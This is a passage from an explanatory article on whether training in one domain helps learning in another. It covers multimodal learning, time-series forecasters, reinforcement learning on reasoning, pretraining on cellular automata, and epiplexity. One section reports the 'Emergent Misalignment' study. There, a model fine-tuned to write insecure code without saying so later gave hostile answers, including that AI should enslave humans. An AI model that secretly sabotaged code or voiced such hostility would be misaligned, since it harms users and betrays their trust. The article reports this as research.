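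The theorems also assume that the learner knows how each reading depends on the factors. In the example, it knows that the second domain responds exactly twice as strongly. Suppose instead that each reading in that domain equals b·θ plus noise, with b unknown. The ten readings give an estimate of the product b·θ, but any nonzero θ fits that product for some b. The second dataset therefore adds no information about θ, and the variance stays at 0.1.

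A wrong guess about the dependence can be worse than ignoring the second dataset. If b is really −2 and the learner assumes it is 2, the combined estimate averages −0.6·θ, which has the wrong sign. A learner without human assumptions would have to discover the dependence itself, which is possible only under further conditions, such as those of Sturma and colleagues on the shapes of the factors' distributions. The theory assumes the dependence is known, which also rules out interference, so it can't predict when training on a second domain will do harm.

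### Experiments with pictures, text and sound

A real network has to learn the dependence through training. To test whether it can, Gupta and colleagues built a system called UML. Existing networks or standard feature extractors turn the data into embeddings, and one shared network then processes both modalities. In the version without labels, the shared network learns to predict the next piece of its input. The researchers then discard the second modality and test how well a simple classifier can sort items of the first.

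Adding the second modality raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points across eight collections. The largest gain was in detecting sarcasm in television clips, where accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. For this task, the network trained on clips and on the words spoken in them, without being told which words went with which clip. The collection has only 690 clips, so the gain amounts to at most 25 more clips classified correctly. The two smallest gains were under 0.4 points. Gupta and colleagues also tried more settings for UML than for the network trained on one modality, which may account for part of the difference.

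The gains were larger when the data had labels. In this version, a shared classifier learned to sort both photographs and sentences into the same categories, such as breeds of pet or models of car. Average accuracy over nine image collections was:

| Labelled photographs per category | Photographs only | With unpaired text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 68.5% |

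The benefit shrinks with more training photographs, as in the example with one shared weight. When the researchers used the full training sets and also adjusted the vision network, average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose by almost 7 points on car models but fell by 0.2 points on one collection of scenes.

The labels make this weaker evidence for the proposal, because they provide categories that a learner with unlabelled data from two unfamiliar fields would not have. No photograph had its own caption, but a photograph labelled "Sphynx" and a sentence describing a Sphynx shared a category that people had supplied. The classifier even started from the average text embedding of each category.

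The tests with sound also relied on people, who had matched 19 or 27 sound categories with photograph categories, such as barking with breeds of dog. Unpaired pictures and text improved sound classification, sounds and text improved picture classification, and using all three modalities worked best.

Gupta and colleagues also estimated how many words of text it takes to replace one photograph. For pet breeds, it took about 1,034 words when the vision and language networks were trained separately, and about 228 with CLIP, whose training on captioned images had already matched the two embedding spaces. These estimates hold only for small amounts of text, because adding more than a few sentences brought little or no further benefit.

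The most relevant result for the proposal is that adding a second modality did not improve on training with one alone when the two were unrelated in meaning. Gupta and colleagues take this to confirm that the gains come from shared meaning. On that reading, UML benefits from the modalities' shared source, and sharing weights isn't enough to make unrelated data useful.

In another experiment, they used the middle layers of BERT, a network that had learned only from text, as the starting point for an image classifier. The classifier became more accurate than one trained from scratch, even when they kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only the layers around them. They attribute this to the language model's knowledge of meaning. But BERT's weights might also perform more general operations that are useful on any sequence. Networks that first train on automata, music or proteins can also learn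 language faster, and shared meaning is a much less likely explanation in those cases.

### Forecasting models trained on many fields

Forecasting is a better place to look for shared structure, because web traffic, temperatures and electricity prices can all have trends, daily cycles and sudden bursts. Several companies and research groups have pretrained networks on large collections of time series from many fields. Given the recent history of a series they were not trained on, these networks forecast its next values without further training.

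Most tests of these models use public data that the models may have seen. To avoid this, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasts only on observations from 2026, and they state that all six pretrained models in the comparison came out before then. They also tested four classical statistical methods and three methods that learned from each dataset separately. The table shows the lowest average error in each category, as a multiple of the error that a simple rule, repeating an earlier value, makes on past data:

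| Series | Pretrained on many fields | Trained on this dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
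| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

The pretrained models did best on the first five groups. On electricity, a classical method called Theta ranked first, but it was not clearly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, the test showed no reliable difference between any of the methods.

This is good performance for networks that were not trained on these series. But most of their advantage on weather and air quality disappears when they are compared with a network trained on the dataset being tested. On air quality, the gap is less than 1%, and the best of six models is more likely to come out ahead than the best of three.

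The advantage was largest on Wikipedia page views, but this may not reflect transfer between fields. One family of models, TimesFM, was pretrained mostly on earlier Wikipedia page views. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series, and TimesFM's lead over another family, Chronos, was 0.53 places on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places elsewhere. The effect is modest and comes from a single field, but it suggests that pretraining on one kind of series can improve a model's forecasts of that kind, even when the training data excludes the test period.

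Leakage of the test data is a more familiar problem. It can be direct, as when *TiRex-2* (2026) notes that the pretraining data for Chronos-2 included the training portions of a popular benchmark. For indirect leakage, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of financial series from different countries, which the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted at the same time. A model trained on one country's series for 2020 therefore already has some information about another country's series for that year.

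In at least one case, direct leakage made little difference. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared Chronos's accuracy on rain gauges whose records are in its training files with its accuracy on nearby gauges that are not in those files, over the same years. Chronos did no better on the gauges in its training data. After adjusting for those gauges being harder to predict, the researchers concluded that any advantage was probably below about 5% to 6%. A likely reason is that pretraining showed the model each day of a record only about once. When the researchers added copies of series to the training data of several models, most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to predict those series noticeably better. The result for rain gauges may not hold for other data, since the paper also cites an earlier experiment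 on a small network in which indirect leakage changed the error by about 12%.

The safest test is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten live datasets in June 2026. The pretrained models mostly beat the classical methods again, but two models that led older benchmarks did much worse here when the score included how well they estimated their uncertainty.

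These results make leakage an unlikely explanation for the overall success of pretrained forecasters, but they don't establish that training on one field improved forecasts in another. Testing that would require comparing the models' forecasts on a new field with those of networks trained on the same amount of data from a single field.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Studies of reinforcement learning come closer to this design, because researchers can train copies of one pretrained language model in different domains. The training program has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards correct answers. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If 2 of 16 attempts are right and each correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.125. The correct attempts score 0.875 above it and the others 0.125 below, so the program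 makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They trained a separate copy of a model on each domain and tested every copy on all six. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables hardly improved without training in the same domain. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

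Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much less on harder tests than on easier ones. A copy of the network trained on all six domains did about as well on each as a copy trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better, though the copy trained on all six had six times as many training problems.

Cheng and colleagues also found a clear case of negative transfer when they compared training on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty with training on mostly hard ones. Training on mostly hard problems gave a higher score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition (21.7% compared with 15.8%), but a lower score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks (73.1% compared with 82.3%). It also lowered the score on one test involving tables by 3 points but raised the score on another by 3.5, so it didn't reduce performance on every task outside mathematics.

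In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found broader transfer with a smaller model and problems that a computer generates and checks. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's score in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6%, and training on logic raised the score in a category called cognition from 11.6% to 24.9%. Some scores fell slightly. For example, training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles presented as text, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

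These gains may overstate how much reasoning transferred. Before this training, the same model solved 48.5% of the problems in MATH, an established benchmark, so its score of 0.8% probably understates how much geometry it knew. The training also rewarded answers in the right format, and a model can score higher in every domain by learning the format without getting better at solving the problems.

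*When Domains Interact*, a February 2026 study by Yang, Wang and colleagues, makes it possible to look at this more closely, because it gives the scores before and after training. The researchers used 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
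| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics barely improved logic. This asymmetry would be surprising if all the gains came from skills that the two domains share.

The science column suggests a simpler explanation. The test was GPQA, whose questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%, both still below guessing. Most of that improvement could come from learning to choose an option and state it clearly. Training on science raised the score to 36.9%, which requires some ability to pick the right answer.

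Training order had large effects. In separate tests, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. The worst order for three domains was science, then mathematics, then logic, which left logic at 63.8%, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Training on a mix of the three domains gave 95.4% on logic and slightly improved science, but lowered mathematics by about 2 points. Interference in this study therefore depended partly on the training schedule.

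Some transfer in reinforcement learning seems to come from a procedure that several domains share. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. The model then used the same method in other subjects, for example to calculate the pressures of gases in a chemical reaction. It averaged 53.2% on three more general tests. Before this training, it had scored 44.7% without running programs and 38.7% when it could run them, so access to the tool was not enough to produce the improvement. But many of the problems in those tests involve calculation, so they are closer to mathematics than their subjects suggest.

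Transfer seems to weaken as tasks become less like the training problems. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mathematics carried over only weakly to tasks that don't require formal reasoning, such as planning an article. But reinforcement learning preserved a more even balance of skills than training the model to imitate worked solutions.

### Does transfer only draw out what pretraining supplied?

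Both Cheng and colleagues and *When Domains Interact* suggest that the models improve at mathematics so easily because they had seen so much of it in pretraining. Training on logic would then teach a model little new mathematics and would mainly get it to use what it had already learned. As evidence, Cheng and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that some models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

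If this explanation is right, the original model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' smaller trained model beat its original when each had a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64, which fits the explanation. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its original throughout. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to deduce who lives in which house, both trained models solved problems that the originals did not. However, both had trained on all six domains, including Zebra puzzles, so this is evidence of learning within a domain, not of transfer between domains. The results also changed with the amount of randomness in the models' answers.

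A weakness of all these studies is that the researchers can't control the pretraining data. *When Domains Interact* acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of overlapping knowledge between the domains or the details of the training method.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, dealt with this by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could be posed about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, context A, but only two-step problems in the other, context B. The researchers varied the number of context B problems. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on problems of every length, half from each context.

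When context B made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, even though they could practise on it during reinforcement learning. They probably produced too few correct answers for the rewards to have much effect. When context B made up 1% of pretraining, the models learned to solve even its 20-step problems.

This supports part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning needed pretraining as a starting point, but the models then solved long problems in a context where pretraining had shown them only the shortest ones. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps then improved pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the pretrained models almost never solved. More training on problems of the original length made correct answers more frequent but did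 not raise pass@128 on those problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws a similar distinction between having basic skills and being able to combine them.

The models had 100 million weights and the two contexts used identical arithmetic, so the 1% threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule. But even in this favourable case, a shared procedure was not enough for transfer to an entirely new context. This is a more serious problem for the proposal than the weak transfer to logic puzzles, because a learner is supposed to apply what it found in old domains to new ones where it has no experience.

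### Unwanted links between distant domains

In the studies so far, researchers were looking for useful transfer. Narrow training can also cause broad, unintended changes. Fine-tuning gives a pretrained model further training on a narrower dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them.

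The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including recommendations of dangerous actions and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code, and then behaved more like that assistant elsewhere.

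This experiment is strong evidence that training in one domain can change behaviour in a distant one without anyone building in the connection. It also gives reason to doubt that a learner will form the links people want. But the link between sabotaging code and being hostile to people probably came from pretraining on human writing, which has many characters who do both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner could find such a link in data with no human subject matter.

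## Training on data without human language

Several research groups have tested whether training on data without language helps a network learn language. They train a new network on data such as sequences of brackets or a simulated grid of cells, then train it on ordinary text. The two datasets don't describe the same things, so a shared source can't explain any benefit. If the first stage helps, either the datasets share form or procedure, or the first stage improved the starting weights in some general way unrelated to structure.

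### From a grid of cells to English

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses automata with random rules. The grid is 12 by 12, and each cell is in one of ten states. Each rule is a tiny, untrained neural network with random weights. It takes in a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next state. Drawing new weights gives a new rule.

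To turn a run of the automaton into a sequence, the researchers cut each grid into 36 blocks of four cells. Each cell has ten possible states, so there are 10,000 possible blocks, and each of these is one token. A token is the unit that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of a word in text. Under many random rules the grid soon freezes or repeats itself, so the researchers keep a sequence only if it is still more than half its original size after compression with gzip.

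They then train a language model with 1.6 billion weights to predict the next token on 164 million tokens of this data. Each sequence has its own rule, about 160,000 in all, so memorising rules is little use. The model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and use it to predict the next one. Finally, they replace the input and output layers, which are specific to the automaton's tokens, and train all the weights on billions of tokens of web text, mathematics or code.

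The table gives the perplexity of networks with 1.6 billion weights on data they had not trained on. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average error in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

| Main training data | No first stage | Educational web pages first | Brackets first | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
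| Web text | 14.66 | 14.66 | 14.36 | 13.82 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 8.16 | 7.91 | 7.70 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

In the largest test, which used a network with three billion weights and 98 billion tokens of web text, training first on automata lowered perplexity by 6%. The network also reached the ordinary network's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, even counting the automata tokens. The improvement looks smaller when measured in bits per token. On the web text in the table, the error fell from 3.87 to 3.79, or about 2%.

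Reasoning scores improved less consistently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share the network solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixture of reasoning tasks, success within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but success on a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. A network that gives more varied answers could produce this pattern without reasoning any better. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the network did not do significantly better than one with no first stage.

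Automata worked better than text as a first stage. When Lee and colleagues instead used 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, almost ten times as much data, perplexity was still about 5% lower with the automata. In the table, a short first stage on text makes almost no difference, probably because the network then trains on billions of tokens of similar text anyway. Automata may give it practice at something it learns only slowly from the web. The result therefore doesn't mean that a network learns more about English from a token of automaton data than from a token of English.

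### Grammars, piano music and proteins

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tried a wider range of data. They began with a small network of roughly 100 million weights and trained it on one of the following:

- sentences from an artificial grammar, with numbers in place of words
- cellular automata with a single row of cells
- piano music, written as a list of notes, timings and pedal movements
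- protein sequences, with one token per amino acid
- random numbers, as a control.

They then trained the network on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. First training it on music, the artificial grammar or the less noisy of two sets of automata clearly lowered its error on this text. With the best of these, it reached the ordinary network's final error using about 60% as many tokens, counting both stages. That is about 1.7 times as fast, close to the best result of Lee and colleagues. In both studies, a first stage without language sped up learning to predict the next word.

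The artificial grammar came in two versions. In one, a few words were very common and most were rare, as in real languages. In the other, all words of the same type were equally common. Both helped equally, so the benefit doesn't come from learning that some symbols appear more often than others.

Training on proteins helped only modestly, and so did training on random numbers, which contain nothing to learn. The gain from proteins therefore isn't good evidence that they share structure with language. Its small size isn't good evidence against shared structure either, because the network seems to have learned little about proteins. Its attention weights, which control how it uses earlier tokens, changed much less than they did with music or grammars. Veitsman and colleagues suspect that using one token per amino acid made the structure of proteins hard to find.

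None of the non-language data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. The less noisy automata raised average scores by an estimated 0.4 percentage points without fine-tuning and 0.7 points with it, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. English Wikipedia raised them by 1.2 and 1.3 points. It also reduced the error on new text much more than music, grammars or automata did.

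### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ on whether more text is a better first stage, and on whether the gains extend beyond predicting the next token. The first difference is probably due to how much text each study already had. Veitsman and colleagues had about 350 million tokens of text in three languages, so English Wikipedia was a valuable addition. Lee and colleagues' main web dataset had nine billion tokens, and a little more text made almost no difference.

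In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report larger experiments that help explain the second disagreement. They trained networks with 500 million to seven billion weights, mostly on 21 billion tokens, using four mixtures of text, code and mathematics. In networks with three billion weights, a first stage of training on automata like those of Lee and colleagues raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by 1.2 points. A first stage on sequences of interleaved brackets raised it by 1.3 points, and one on ordinary text raised it by only 0.2.

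The grammar benchmark BLiMP tests whether a network gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried brackets with 12 combinations of network size and training mixture. Scores on the general benchmarks improved stably in ten of them, but BLiMP scores did so in only one. Veitsman and colleagues used many grammar tests of this kind and Lee and colleagues used none, so both could be right about their own tests.

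The size of the network is a less likely explanation. Training on brackets raised the general scores at all four sizes, by an average of 0.8 points with 500 million weights, 1.4 with one billion, 1.3 with three billion and 0.6 with seven billion. A gain of around one point would also have been hard to detect in Veitsman and colleagues' tests, so their results don't rule out a gain that small.

The choice of automata may also have affected the results. Veitsman and colleagues used about 1,820 rules, far fewer than Lee and colleagues, and a network that sees the same rule many times has less need to infer rules from context. Neither study varied the number of rules while keeping everything else the same.

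On one of the four training mixtures, which included many academic papers, training on brackets produced no general gains in networks with one billion or three billion weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also trained most of their networks only once, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

### What carries over

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each position draw on information from earlier positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. After the automaton stage, Lee and colleagues reset either kind to random values, then trained the network on text or code. In both cases, resetting the attention layers caused the largest loss of the automaton stage's benefit. Keeping the MLP layers made little difference on code and was slightly harmful on web text, which suggests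 that these layers had learned things specific to automata.

Predicting automata makes heavy use of the attention layers. Each grid takes up 38 tokens, including start and end markers. To predict a block, the network has to attend to the same block in the previous grid, 38 tokens back, and to the blocks around it.

Text often requires something similar. If a story introduces Harriet Vane, a network can predict "Vane" after a later "Harriet" by finding the earlier "Harriet" and copying what came next. Induction heads are the parts of attention layers that do this. After the automaton stage, Lee and colleagues' networks had 22 times as many induction heads as networks with random weights. But training on ordinary text also produces induction heads, so this doesn't establish that the early ones caused the later gains.

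Yamaguchi and colleagues tested recall directly by having a network repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Training on brackets before language reduced the error in all 12 combinations, and the reduction was stable in seven. They conclude that a first stage without language improves retrieval over long distances, not grammar. Retrieval would be a procedure shared across domains, since closing a bracket, updating a grid and recalling a surname all require finding the right earlier item.

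Lee and colleagues put more weight on inferring a hidden rule from examples. Bracket sequences offer much less practice at this because they all follow the same rule, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found them about as useful as automata, which favours retrieval as the explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, training on automata clearly helped more than training on brackets when models were tested on web text, so inferring rules may also help.

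The result for a task called Set is harder to explain. The network receives a sequence such as "1 2 2" and has to write it without duplicates, as "1 2". In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, training on Set lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. They suggest that the task requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, not where they appeared. But to write the remaining tokens in order, the network would also seem to need to track its position in the original sequence.

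Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that Set was one of the most useful first stages for text. This may be because they used short sequences and only a few million tokens, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion. Jiang and colleagues found that more practice wasn't always better, and a very long first stage on such a narrow task might do harm. After training on 2.1 million tokens of simple tasks, their networks needed only 55% as much web text to reach the usual error.

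Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the first stage merely gave the weights a better general scale. On small algorithmic tests, the benefit disappeared when they scrambled the order of the first-stage tokens, which destroyed the pattern. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on a network with 400 million weights. The automaton-trained weights lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32, while random weights with the same overall statistics lowered it only to 17.77. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the network learned.

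Attention layers don't always matter most. When Jiang and colleagues kept only one kind of layer from the first stage of training, attention layers were more useful for pure code, but MLP layers were more useful for ordinary text. Their first-stage tasks were very different from automata, so which layers are most useful probably depends on the first-stage tasks.

Keeping every layer from the first stage can also work less well than keeping only some. On a test of recalling one item from a list of 30 pairs, a small network with no first stage scored 11%. A network first trained on Set scored 19% with all its layers kept and 89% with only the attention layers kept. Jiang and colleagues then combined these attention layers with MLP layers from a network trained on an automaton. The combined network averaged 89% across four tests of recall, addition and sorting, compared with 57% for a network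 with no first stage. A skill learned from one dataset can therefore be more useful elsewhere once it is separated from what the network learned alongside it.

### How much structure can a limited learner extract?

Lee and colleagues' gzip filter removes repetitive automata but keeps noisy ones, because noise doesn't compress. Noise is poor training data. The noisier automata in Veitsman and colleagues' study gave an early advantage that had disappeared by 220 million tokens of text. A better filter would also distinguish structure from noise.

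Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does this. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it considers only programs that run within a fixed time. Each program P assigns a probability to every possible version of the data X, and the best one has the smallest value of

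|P| + E[ log₂(1/P(X)) ]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average over the possible data. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is the value of |P| for the best program, and the second term is the part that remains unpredictable.

A million coin tosses have high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives every outcome the same probability. A longer program is worthwhile only when it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds in its own length. A program containing the vocabulary and grammar of English would do this for a large collection of English text.

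The time limit changes what counts as noise. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, their output has almost no epiplexity for a fast learner.

Searching for the best program isn't practical, but a network's training record gives a rough estimate. Suppose a network trains on six blocks of a million tokens each. Its average error on each block, before it has learned from the tokens in question, is 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2, 3 and 3 bits per token. The estimate adds up how far each block's error was above the final error of 3:

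(2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) × 1,000,000 = 3.7 million bits

If the data were noise and the error stayed at 5 throughout, the estimate would be zero. If the data were a simple repeating pattern and the error fell from 5 to 0 within 10,000 tokens, the estimate would be at most 50,000 bits. The same data can also contain less structure for a weaker learner. A learner with only enough compute for the first three blocks would end with an error of 3.5, and the estimate would be 1.5 + 0.5 + 0, or 2 million bits.

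This method usually gives a figure several times higher than a more rigorous method that Finzi and colleagues developed, in which one network learns from data that another generates. The two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so the rougher method is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring exact amounts.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on the simplest automata, which have one row of cells that are either on or off. A rule sets a cell's next state for each of the eight possible combinations of the cell and its two neighbours, so eight bits specify any rule. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks learned almost at once. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving slowly. Only rule 54 gave high epiplexity, even though all three rules are equally short.

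A network without enough computing power to run rule 54 step by step has to learn the rule's effects, such as shapes that travel along the row and collide. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues let a network write out the intermediate steps. Epiplexity dropped abruptly once the network had enough computing power, probably because it had found the short rule and no longer needed the longer list of shapes and collisions.

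The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but working out the moves from the position requires a better understanding of the board. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, networks trained this way were about as good at chess puzzles as those trained with the moves first, and better at judging which side was ahead.

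Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because the structure may be irrelevant to the new task. Epiplexity also describes only one dataset at a time, so proteins and piano music could both have high epiplexity without sharing any structure.

### Choosing data by epiplexity

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested whether epiplexity could help people choose training data. During training, their program fitted a curve to the network's error on each of 30 data collections and estimated how much epiplexity more tokens from that collection would add. It then drew more data from the collections with the highest estimates.

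The gains were small. Average accuracy on ten language tests was:

| Weights in the network | Data in proportion to size | Best earlier method | Chosen by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The fitted curves also estimate how much data from one collection reduces the error on another. Most of the improvement on each collection came from its own data. Only a few links between collections were strong, and some ran mainly in one direction. This is evidence against the idea that training on one domain helps a lot with most others, but it is indirect, because Su and colleagues didn't check the links by training networks with and without each collection.

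They also tried to generate useful data from scratch. One language model writes text and a second trains on it. The first receives a reward based on how much the second's error has fallen across the text written so far. When both models started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on human writing, the second model's average score on seven English tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Most of this gain didn't depend on the epiplexity reward, since text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0.

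When both models started from random weights, the scores didn't improve. This isn't surprising, because nothing in the process contained any English. The reward encouraged the first model to write learnable text, whether or not that text resembled a human language.

### Learning from the rules of a game

A network that starts from random weights can do much better if the rules of its task determine what counts as success. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. Its network takes in a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move, and AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search program's choices and the final result. Better estimates make the search stronger, which produces better games to learn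 from.

The rules and the training method are both short, but Finzi and colleagues point out that the resulting network plays at a superhuman level and stores megabytes of information about things like openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By Kolmogorov complexity, almost none of this information is new, because a short program could recreate the network by repeating the training. That would take thousands of hours on specialised processors, so for anyone without that much computing power, the network contains a great deal of information they couldn't get from the rules alone.

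AlphaZero is strong evidence that a learner can acquire detailed knowledge without human examples, although people still supplied the rules. It is much weaker evidence for transfer. The same training method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network's inputs and outputs are specific to chess, so it can't process a Go position. Much of what it learned, such as how much a bishop is worth, is true only because of the rules of chess, and further self-play would only produce more chess data.

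## Can a learner do without human assumptions?

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and networks learn English faster after practising on a grid of cells. Such results can be read as evidence that a learner needs no human knowledge of particular domains, such as chess openings or English grammar. That may be largely true, depending on what counts as human knowledge. The results can also be read as evidence that a learner needs no assumptions at all, which is provably false.

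### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has to predict whether an alarm will sound from the positions of two switches. It has seen three of the four possible cases:

| Switch A | Switch B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | silent |
| on | off | sounds |
| off | on | sounds |
| on | on | ? |

The rule "the alarm sounds if at least one switch is on" fits the three known cases, and so does "the alarm sounds if exactly one switch is on". The two rules give different predictions for the fourth case, in which both switches are on. A learner with no reason to favour either rule might as well guess at random.

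More data wouldn't help if every possible pattern of sounding and silence were equally likely. With 20 switches there are more than a million cases, and a learner that had seen all but one would still have only a 50% chance of getting the last one right.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of several results now called no-free-lunch theorems. Every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases if all possible yes-or-no problems count equally, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Another version involves no averaging. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly, even though a different learner would get everything right.

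A learner can therefore beat guessing only if it has an inductive bias, meaning that it treats some rules as more likely than others. The theorem does not require this bias to come from people. Evolution presumably supplied much of the bias in human learning, and a network can learn a bias from one dataset and apply it to the next.

Unlabelled data create a similar problem. Suppose that a collection of photographs shows a ball whose size and brightness vary independently. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a network trained on such photographs cannot discover these two factors and represent each with its own number without assumptions about both the learning method and the data.

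To see why, suppose that size s and brightness b follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define two new factors:

u = (s + b) / √2 and v = (s − b) / √2

Like size and brightness, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws u and v at random, converts them back to size and brightness, and then draws the ball will produce the same photographs equally often. A learner therefore can't tell from any number of photographs whether the real factors are size and brightness or u and v, even though changing u alone changes both the size and the brightness.

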